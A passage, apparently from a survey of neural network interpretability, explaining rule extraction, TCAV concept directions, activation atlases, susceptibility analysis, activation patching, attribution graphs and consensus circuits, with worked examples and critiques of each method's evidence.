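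An exact rule list can be unreadable even when the network has a short description of another kind. A list of linear formulas would need one rule for every piece, although "fold the interval 20 times" describes the whole network. Lists for classifiers can be shorter because neighbouring regions with the same class can share a rule, but NN2Rules still needed thousands of rules for nine neurons.

### Rules for deeper networks

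Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, gave up exactness to handle deeper networks. Earlier methods began with rules about the last hidden layer and replaced each condition with a set of rules about the layer before it. A rule with three conditions, each replaced by ten rules, becomes 1,000 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

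Their method, ECLAIRE, avoids this by treating each hidden layer separately. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in one layer, and turns the tree into rules. For each rule, it fits another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold. It then combines the resulting rules from every layer into one list, which predicts by majority vote. ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time, while the earlier methods took exponential time.

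The table compares ECLAIRE with a tree-based method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In the first task, the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5, and the other eight inputs are irrelevant.

| Task | Neurons in each hidden layer | ECLAIRE: fidelity (rules) | Outputs only: fidelity (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two | 64, 32, 16 | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
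| Breast cancer subtype | 128, 16 | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 64, 32, 16 | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Recognising 26 letters | 128, 64 | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

Looking inside the network helped a lot on the first task. Neither relevant input predicts the label alone, so the ordinary tree had no useful first split, and it would have similar trouble with the example network. The hidden layers have already combined the two inputs, which makes the pattern easier to find. On the medical and physics tasks in the table, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points of fidelity but needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters, it did worse than the simpler method, and neither result would be much use as an explanation.

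### Recent results

Researchers have since tried to make rules shorter and easier to read. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) evolves rule sets over 200 generations. The program keeps the rule sets that best match the network's outputs, then combines and mutates them. A second objective rewards rule sets with few conditions.

The tests used breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data, and networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Without the second objective, the rule sets had between 39 and 197 conditions on average, depending on the dataset and the data split. Adding this objective reduced the averages to between 1.5 and 14. On cases similar to the training data, these short rule sets predicted the true labels at most 5.3 percentage points less accurately than the network.

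In an April 2026 study, Fossemò and colleagues had less success fitting logical theories to networks that predict recipe preferences. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and modelled one person. A theory is a short list of rewards and penalties. One, for example, rewards vegetables, meat and difficult recipes, and penalises stewing and dairy products in first courses. For each pair of recipes, the network's output was a preference for one or the other, or "uncertain", and the global theories matched it on about 65% to 74% of pairs. Learning a theory from 190 pairs with all the input features took about six hours, and the result matched the network on only 65% of pairs.

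Fidelity reached 98% for theories that cover only slight variations of one pair, but the network can give over 90% of such variations the same output, which leaves little to explain. Fidelity fell to about 85% with larger variations and to about 65% with the largest.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains graph neural networks with rules in English. These networks classify each node of a graph, such as a scientific paper in a citation graph, using information about the node and its neighbourhood. The program first picks a few "exemplars" for each class, which are nodes whose internal representations in the network are close to those of many other nodes with the same predicted class.

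For each exemplar, a language model then gets one sample of nodes that the exemplar represents and another of nodes that it doesn't. The model writes a short computer program to tell the two samples apart, revises it after seeing its mistakes, and translates the resulting rule into English. The explanation of a class combines the rules for its exemplars, and a node fits the explanation if it satisfies at least one of them.

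These explanations had a fidelity of 78% to 93% on eight graphs, while three earlier methods never exceeded 56% and often produced no usable rule. One explanation also revealed a flaw in a network. In a graph of active and inactive users, the inactive ones mostly have active neighbours, but the rule for inactive users described the opposite. Armgaan and colleagues examined the network's predictions and found that it wrongly labelled the neighbours as inactive too, so the rule accurately described the network's behaviour.

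One limitation is that the rules can refer to the classes the network predicts for neighbouring nodes, so a reader would have to run the network on those nodes before applying such a rule.

Armgaan and colleagues also showed 60 people the same explanations as text and as pictures of part of the graph. Each person made five comparisons, and they preferred the text in 200 of the 300. This is good evidence that people like the text better, but it doesn't show that they understood the network better, because they didn't have to predict its outputs.

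### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

The main objection to surrogates is that they can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. For example, a lending model might use only income, while in the dataset all the high earners live in a few postcodes where nobody else lives. A rule based on postcodes would match every decision in the data, but it would be wrong about how the model decides and would fail when a high earner moved elsewhere.

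A surrogate can use the right input features and still fail outside its domain. For example, the single rule "output $x_1 - x_2$" matches the example network only where $x_1 \ge x_2$.

NeuroRule provides a real example, although Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy rather than fidelity. They trained networks on cases with ordinary measurements and held back those with extreme ones. For one split of the breast cancer data, the network classified every ordinary test case correctly and the short rule sets classified 94.7% correctly, so the two agreed on 94.7% of these cases. On the extreme cases, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 92.5%, so they disagreed on at least 16.6% of them and fidelity was at most 83.4%.

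Kodavanti and colleagues count this as a success because the rules generalise better than the network. The rules are better for diagnosing cancer in those cases, but someone who used them to explain the network would miss many of its mistakes.

Fitting the rules to a wider range of inputs can make them less accurate on realistic ones. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules using only random inputs labelled by the network. On another split of the breast cancer data, this lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 89.9% to 82.4%. They suspect that the network behaves erratically where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced this behaviour at the expense of realistic cases. A small surrogate can't match the network on every input, so someone has to decide which inputs matter most.

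An exact list from NN2Rules avoids these failures because it covers every combination of categories. But it relates only inputs to outputs and omits the network's intermediate steps, so it can't predict the effect of ablating a neuron.

Some older methods keep the intermediate steps by writing rules for each neuron. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that this treats every neuron as a meaningful yes-or-no concept, whereas networks spread each concept over many neurons, so rules about groups of neurons might work better. They think surrogates that only query the network suit deep networks best, but warn that these approximations may be incomplete or inaccurate.

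### When a summary of behaviour is enough

Many people who want an explanation don't need to know the mechanism. A bank's auditor may only want to know which applicants the model rejects. The auditor can learn this from a surrogate with 99% fidelity on the bank's own applicants, whatever happens inside the network, and can check the surrogate on new applicants.

The bank could also use the surrogate instead of the network. The rules would then make the decisions themselves, so they would explain those decisions exactly, and the bank would only have to decide whether the rules were accurate enough. TREPAN's results suggest that training a network first can still be worthwhile, since the trees it extracted from networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

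This is a good reply when the claim is about most inputs and the inputs in use resemble the tested ones. It is much weaker when the claim is that the network never does something, because a fidelity of 99% leaves one input in a hundred unexplained. The results of Lal and Mithal suggest that the network makes errors more often on those inputs than on others.

The evidence also comes from fairly small networks, mostly with inputs that people can easily name, such as age, income or ingredients. The largest network in the ECLAIRE experiments had 248 hidden neurons in five layers, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods were designed for networks with three or fewer hidden layers. GnnXemplar handled a graph with 169,343 nodes, but a large graph doesn't require a large network. None of these experiments was an attempt to explain a language model.

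Fossemò and colleagues point out that images, audio and raw text would need an extra step to extract concepts that rules could refer to. Without that step, rules for an image network would be conditions on individual pixels, which nobody could interpret even if they were exact.

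## Finding patterns across many neurons and layers

Rules for an image network could refer to groups of neurons instead of single pixels, but someone would have to choose the groups, and a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than eight million pairs alone. Researchers can instead record the activity of many neurons on a large dataset and search the recordings for patterns. A pattern may come from the network, the dataset or the search settings. Researchers usually use ablation to check whether the network relies on it.

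### Rules between layers

In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) search for rules of the form $X \to Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are groups of neurons in different layers. In such a rule, the neurons in $Y$ are usually active when those in $X$ are. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, starts at the output, with a set of class labels as $X$ and a group of neurons in the last hidden layer as $Y$. It then uses that group as the new $X$ and looks for a matching group one layer earlier. The arrows therefore run against the direction of the computation, and they show correlation rather than cause.

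ExplaiNN first replaces every activation with 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise, so each input becomes a row of ones and zeros. Two layers of 20 neurons each allow about a trillion rules, and many of them will hold by coincidence, so ExplaiNN needs a way to select which rules to keep.

It uses the minimum description length principle, under which we choose the rules that let us describe the whole table in the fewest bits. Without rules, we have to list the inputs on which each neuron is active, one neuron at a time. For a neuron active on $k$ of $n$ inputs, this takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits, plus a few more to encode $k$. A rule is worth keeping if it saves more bits than it takes to state.

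The supplement to *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* gives an example with 100 inputs and four neurons. Neuron A is active on 40 inputs, B on 35, C on 33 and D on 35. B and C are both active on 30 of A's 40 inputs. If the three neurons were independent, we would expect only about five. The candidate rule is A → {B, C}.

| What we have to send | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
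|---|---|---|
| Where A is active | 93 | 93 |
| On which of A's 40 inputs the rule holds | – | 30 |
| Where else B is active | 90 | 26 |
| Where else C is active | 88 | 17 |
| Where D is active | 90 | 90 |
| The counts and the rule itself | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 376 | 284 |

The rule shortens the message by about a quarter, so ExplaiNN would keep it.

Real activations are noisier than this, and one inactive neuron would break a strict rule. So ExplaiNN lets a rule apply when at least $l$ of the neurons on the left are active, and hold when at least $k$ of those on the right are. It picks the $l$ and $k$ that give the shortest message, counting the part that lists the exceptions. With $l = 1$, a rule can cover any one of several labels. ExplaiNN builds its list of rules greedily, adding rules and merging similar ones until the message stops shrinking, so it may miss the best list.

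The search took up to six hours on image classifiers trained on ImageNet and produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. In the network VGG-S, one rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. An image optimised to activate all five shows the typical face of these breeds, while images optimised for each neuron separately are hard to interpret. Great Danes had three rules, each for a different coat colour and pattern. A single image optimised for the whole class blurs these coats together. For another group of breeds, the chain of rules led back to neurons that respond to animals seen from the side. Fischer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, because side views are common among the training photographs.

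In VGG-S and a version of it retrained to recognise flowers, the groups of neurons linked to flower classes looked almost the same, though the colours were more intense in the retrained network. This suggests that retraining mostly connected existing features to new labels. Examining any single neuron would not have supported this conclusion about the whole network.

To test the rules, Fischer and colleagues set to zero the weights connecting each class to the neurons in its rules. Accuracy on the class fell much further than when they removed the same number of random weights, and in most cases it fell to zero. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but the comparison is lenient because a random selection includes neurons that are rarely active for the class, and removing their weights changes little. A harder test would have used neurons that are just as active for the class but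 appear in no rule. The experiment also covered only the last step of each chain.

The compression score guards against coincidences in the sample, and in tests on artificial data ExplaiNN recovered planted rules accurately even with a lot of noise. But it can still pick up real correlations that the network ignores. For example, if most photographs of boats show water, a neuron for water will often be active when the output is "boat", even if its weight to that label is zero or negative.

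The choice of threshold can also create or hide a rule, even though the network stays the same. In the example network, the output is above zero on almost every input, so at a threshold of 0 no rule can usefully link it to the hidden neurons. But at a threshold of 0.5 for all three neurons, the output is on exactly when one of the hidden neurons is on.

VisionLogic, a later framework described in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (2025), also extracts logic rules from image classifiers. It draws boxes around the image regions that match a rule's conditions, which makes the conditions easier to name.

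### Directions for human concepts

ExplaiNN finds groups of neurons, and people then have to work out what they mean. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in which an analyst first picks a concept, such as "striped". The method then measures how that concept affects a class, such as "zebra".

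The analyst collects photographs that show the concept and a set of random photographs, runs the network on both, and records the activations in one layer $l$. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept's direction $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from the concept photographs.

Let $f_l(x)$ be the layer's activations on the input $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that later layers use to turn them into a score for class $k$. Moving the activations slightly along $v$ raises the score if $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$ is positive. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs $X_k$ for which this happens:

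$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used image networks, the concept "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, "arms" for dumbbells and "female" for aprons. In a medical network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease had a fairly high score for the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, so the score suggested a plausible cause of that error.

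Any set of photographs produces a direction, even a random set, so a concept can get an extreme score by chance. If only linear steps lie between the layer and the class score, the gradient is the same for every input, so any direction that affects the class score gets a score of exactly 0 or 1, even if the direction is random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This check removed a false result in which "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer.

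The same check can reject a real effect. One example is the version of the example network that outputs "yes" when its two inputs differ by more than one half, with those inputs treated as the layer. Among the inputs that produce "yes", raising $x_1$ pushes the output towards "yes" on half of them and away from it on the other half. The concept "$x_1$ is large" therefore scores 0.5, and the test would treat it as unrelated to the output, even though the output depends heavily on $x_1$. The score also counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that raises the output for a class by a negligible amount on every photograph gets the maximum score of 1.

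Choosing the photographs is hard because they usually share features besides the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. A class might therefore score high for "CEO" only because it involves suits.

They tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly control. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often the captions were right. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores for the two closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps from the same kind of network identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when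 guessing would give 50%. However, the experiment removed captions from the input and didn't ablate the concept's direction inside the network.

TCAV scores cover a whole class of inputs, so they are more global than attributions for single photographs. But researchers can only test concepts they have already thought of. For example, nobody would have tested "copyright tag" as a concept for horses before the tag turned up in the heatmaps.

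### Maps of activation space

Mapping a network's activations can reveal patterns that researchers didn't think to look for. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They ran it on a million photographs and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each. A layer might have 512 activations per position. They reduced these to two dimensions with UMAP, a program designed to keep similar points close together, then divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and generated an image that would produce roughly that average. The result is a grid of small pictures, with animal heads in one region, for example, and text or water in others. Each cell has a label showing the class that its average activations most support.

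Carter and colleagues compared two classes, "grey whale" and "great white shark". One picture on the shark side resembled the stitching on a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". The network seemed to use the same combination of neurons for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". The network also seemed to recognise scuba divers partly with neurons for steam locomotives, because air tanks look a bit like boilers.

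Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five. The researchers also compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it did more than cover up the original object. This experiment tests predictions that came from the atlas, but it shows only that the pasted object matters. An ablation might identify the neurons responsible, which this experiment does not. Carter and colleagues picked the examples by hand and note that many comparisons reveal no such weakness.

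An atlas can also show combinations of activations that no input produces. In the example network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never active together, but a cell containing the activations (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) would have an average of (0.2, 0.2), so its picture would show both as active. Larger cells make this more likely, while very small ones make the map too big to read. UMAP's settings can also change the layout a lot. Carter and colleagues traced paths across their maps, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but they warn that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth among the original activations. They also tried ordinary clustering instead of a grid and rejected it because the pictures looked worse. That is a reasonable way to design a display, but it gives readers little reason to trust the map.

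Atlases are also hard to compare, because those of two networks, or even of two layers, do not line up. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses this by giving every neuron a position in a shared space. SemanticLens collects the data relevant to each neuron and uses a second, multimodal model suited to that type of data to turn it into one vector. An analyst can then search the network like a database, or compare the concepts in networks with different architectures or training procedures.

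The map now depends on the second model, so two neurons will look alike if that model doesn't distinguish what they respond to. Giving each neuron a single vector is also a strong simplification. The ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow at high activations and to dogs at lower ones would get only one position, so a search for snow or dogs might miss it. Analysts would still have to ablate the neurons a search finds.

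### Responses to shifts in the data

Rules, concept directions and maps all start from activations, but *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weights. It examines how each part of a language model would respond if the model's training data contained slightly more of a certain kind of text. The paper calls this response a *susceptibility*, a term from physics that describes, for example, how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

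To estimate it, they do not retrain the model. They begin at the trained weights $w^*$ and let a sampling program wander through nearby settings, with a preference for settings where the loss stays low. At each setting $w$, they measure two things. The first is $\phi_C(w)$, the rise in the average loss $L$ when only the weights of one component $C$ change. The second is the loss $\ell_{xy}(w)$ on one particular token $y$ after the text $x$, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The susceptibility of the component to that token is

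$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Suppose the component is a single weight $w$ with trained value 0. The average loss rises by $w^2/2$ as the weight moves, and the loss on our token rises by $a w^2/2$. If the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)\,\sigma^4.$$

For a token that depends on the weight more than average, $a$ is above 1 and the susceptibility is negative. Adding more of this token to the data would constrain the weight more tightly.

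The *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights overall. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained loss shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ becomes small. A weight whose changes raise the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, and a weight that can change without affecting the loss adds nothing. A component's susceptibility is roughly the rate at which its coefficient changes as the data shift.

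Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that it suppresses the token. But they first subtract the average over tokens, which complicates how to read positive values. In the one-weight example, a token with $a = 0$ does not depend on the weight, yet it has a positive susceptibility of $\sigma^4/2$. So a positive value can mean either that the component suppresses the token or that it matters less for this token than for most.

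They tested the method on a small transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. They computed the susceptibility of each head to a large sample of tokens and extracted the principal components of the resulting table. The second component separated the five heads of the "induction circuit" from the other eleven. This circuit continues repeated text, for example by predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" appeared earlier. The result held in all four training runs they examined.

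Researchers had already identified the circuit by other means, so this is a useful check that susceptibilities can recover known structure. But the component that reveals it accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so someone who did not already know about the circuit might have ignored it. Susceptibilities correlate very weakly with the effect of ablating the same heads. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means that ablation doesn't confirm them token by token.

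*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plots the susceptibilities of a model of the same size on a two-dimensional map. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) analyse a larger model, Pythia-14M, and avoid drawing conclusions from such maps. They link each of 780,000 tokens in context to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, and find 510 clusters, which are groups with many links inside and few to other tokens. Many of the clusters reflect a token's function and not just its identity. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from those that mark italics. Different letters share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Another set of clusters follows the parts of an HTML tag in order, from the opening bracket to the closing one.

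Of the 510 clusters, 259 match a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a related model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also stay fairly well separated when Gordon and colleagues compute the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. So the clusters are probably not an accident of one small model, though the two methods could also match because both reflect obvious patterns in the text. The number of clusters depends on how many neighbours each token has and on the cutoff for separation. The search discards the dense middle of the data as too poorly separated, so the clusters leave out many tokens. Each cluster groups similar tokens in context but does not show how the model computes its predictions for them.

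### Testing susceptibilities by retraining

Susceptibilities predict the effect of changing the training data, so the most direct test is to change the data and retrain. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the component for the induction circuit to select tokens, then trained copies of the small transformer with these tokens weighted at 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight. The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the weight was 0. At 4 times the normal weight, it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

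This confirms that the selected tokens drive the formation of the circuit. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because many of those tokens repeat earlier text, and any account of the circuit predicts that a model needs repetition to learn it. Comparing the selected tokens with repeated tokens chosen by hand would have shown what the susceptibilities added.

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is harder to predict by common sense. They trained networks to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data fit two rules equally well: check the nesting, or merely count whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Test strings such as "))((" reveal which rule a network has learned, because only networks that check the nesting reject them. When two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient.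 Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other, then trained 100 networks on each of three datasets:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the revealing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings meant to penalise nesting | 0.004 |
| With extra strings meant to penalise counting | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting solution. But the strings meant to raise the counting solution's coefficient lowered it, and lowered the nesting solution's coefficient even more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method can steer training than that the explanation of why it works is correct. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies susceptibilities to Turing machines, simple abstract computers whose programs are written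 out in full, which could make it easier to check what susceptibilities recover.

A more serious doubt concerns the sampling program. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the standard sampler in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Under the usual settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the sampler enough to preserve the predictions, the results reflected little except the restriction. Estimates from such a sampler may therefore describe models quite unlike the trained one. Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, and the problem may be smaller in a model with 3 million parameters. However, Baker and colleagues also name sampling quality as their main limitation.

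Ji and colleagues then compared local learning coefficients with ablation. They used ordinary interventions to find a circuit of 26 components that matches closing brackets to opening ones. Removing the part of the activations that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size barely changed it. With a different sampler, they estimated coefficients for all 144 attention heads and MLPs on the bracket task. The resulting ranking correlated fairly well with the ranking by ablation, at 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, so the agreement may not extend far beyond the artificial task.

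They also followed the model through training, using a simpler measure of how steeply the loss rises around a component's weights. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating that component. Most of this agreement came from a trend that all the components shared, because the correlation was still 0.50 with the median ablation effect over the whole model. The result is therefore weak evidence about individual components.

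The eight attention heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so ablating them all does far more damage than the separate ablations combined. Ji and colleagues added up the measure over the eight heads. Changes in this total during training had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of ablating all eight together.

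## From the circuit of one prompt to the circuit of a task

Circuit researchers usually start with a single prompt. They look for the parts of the model that produce its answer, then try to extend the result to every prompt of the same kind. The task they study most often is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

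### Patching one prompt

*Activation patching* compares two prompts. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour, and the "corrupted" prompt is as similar as possible but has a different answer. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John". Researchers record the model's activations on both prompts, then rerun the clean prompt while replacing the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation from the corrupted run. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the component carries information that the answer depends on. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the original answer.

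The result depends on the choice of corrupted input. In the example network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, the clean input (0.7, 0.2) gives $h_1 = 0.5$, $h_2 = 0$ and an output of 0.5.

| Corrupted input | Output after patching $h_1$ | Output after patching $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1 |

With the first corrupted input, only $h_1$ seems to matter. With the second, both neurons do.

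Patching also needs a separate run for each component. Qwen3 4B, a fairly small language model, has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and about 350,000 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the corrupted one, and $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. The estimate is exact if $L$ changes linearly with the activation. It can fail badly if, for example, a later neuron is inactive on the clean prompt, because the gradient through that neuron is then zero even if patching would activate it.

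A variant, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by applying Integrated Gradients along the path between the two prompts. Relevance patching instead changes the rules of the backward pass, following layer-wise relevance propagation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every point on the path the same weight, although the activation may change faster at some points than at others. They weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. With this correction, circuits from different samples of the same kind of prompt overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

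### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues explain single prompts with *attribution graphs*, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. The resulting model often behaves differently from the original. For their 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in about half of a set of test texts. So for each prompt, they measure the transcoders' errors and add them back as fixed corrections. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations and the attention patterns, which record how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one.

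The adjusted model gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, and influences between features become additive. If $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$ before its threshold, then

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is an edge in the graph, so researchers can follow the largest edges back from the answer to the words. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

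In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the answer. "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects the attention patterns.

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges specific to the prompt. Suppose a feature adds 2 to another feature's input per unit of activation when an attention head passes on the whole signal. On a prompt where the head passes on 90% of the signal, the connection strength $w$ is 1.8. On another prompt, where the head mostly attends elsewhere and passes on 10%, $w$ is 0.2. The graph for the first prompt contains the value 1.8 but no explanation of why the head attended to the first feature's position.

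Sometimes the graph leaves out the part people want to know about. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the answer, but not how the model found the word that followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War also does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

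The error terms are also specific to one prompt, and nothing in the graph explains them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. An attribution graph can also be wrong about the mechanism, because it describes the adjusted stand-in rather than the original model. Changing a feature had similar effects in both models after one layer, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

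### A consensus over 1,000 examples

Researchers can look for the circuit of a task by finding a circuit for each of many prompts and keeping the parts that recur. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how well this works on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each.

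For each model and task, they took 1,000 examples and defined the circuit $C_i$ of example $i$ as the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The consensus circuit contains the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ circuits:

$$S_P = \Big\{c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c \in C_i] \geq P\Big\}.$$

Their main results use $P = 50\%$. To see how the rule works, suppose there are only four prompts and each circuit has four units.

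| Prompt | Units in its circuit | Units also in the consensus circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | a, b, e, f | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | a, c, g, h | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | a, i, j, k | 1 of 4 |

Unit a appears in all four circuits, and b and c appear in two each, so the consensus circuit is {a, b, c}. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

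In the table, it is 50%. With $P = 100\%$, only unit a would remain and reuse would be 25%.

Li and Subramani also measured whether a circuit is specific to its task. Let $\Delta_T^U$ be the drop in accuracy on task $T$ when they ablate the consensus circuit of task $U$. The *specificity gap* of $T$ is

$$\Delta_T^T - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{U \neq T} \Delta_T^U.$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. These drops were measured on 200 separate examples per task.

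| Units | Discovery method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are task-specific but hardly recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with their averages instead of with zero.

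For the Gemma models, the high reuse under EAP-IG is almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so each example's circuit contains 24 components, and on addition nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 have at least 22 in common, whatever the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were also MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without doing the same computation.

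The 5.4-point gap for relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was close to zero.

Neuron reuse is low but higher than chance. If each example's top 10% were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, so reuse would be practically zero. On most tasks, ablating the recurring neurons also does far more damage than ablating the same number of random ones. But the recurring neurons make up very little of what the attribution method selects on any one prompt.

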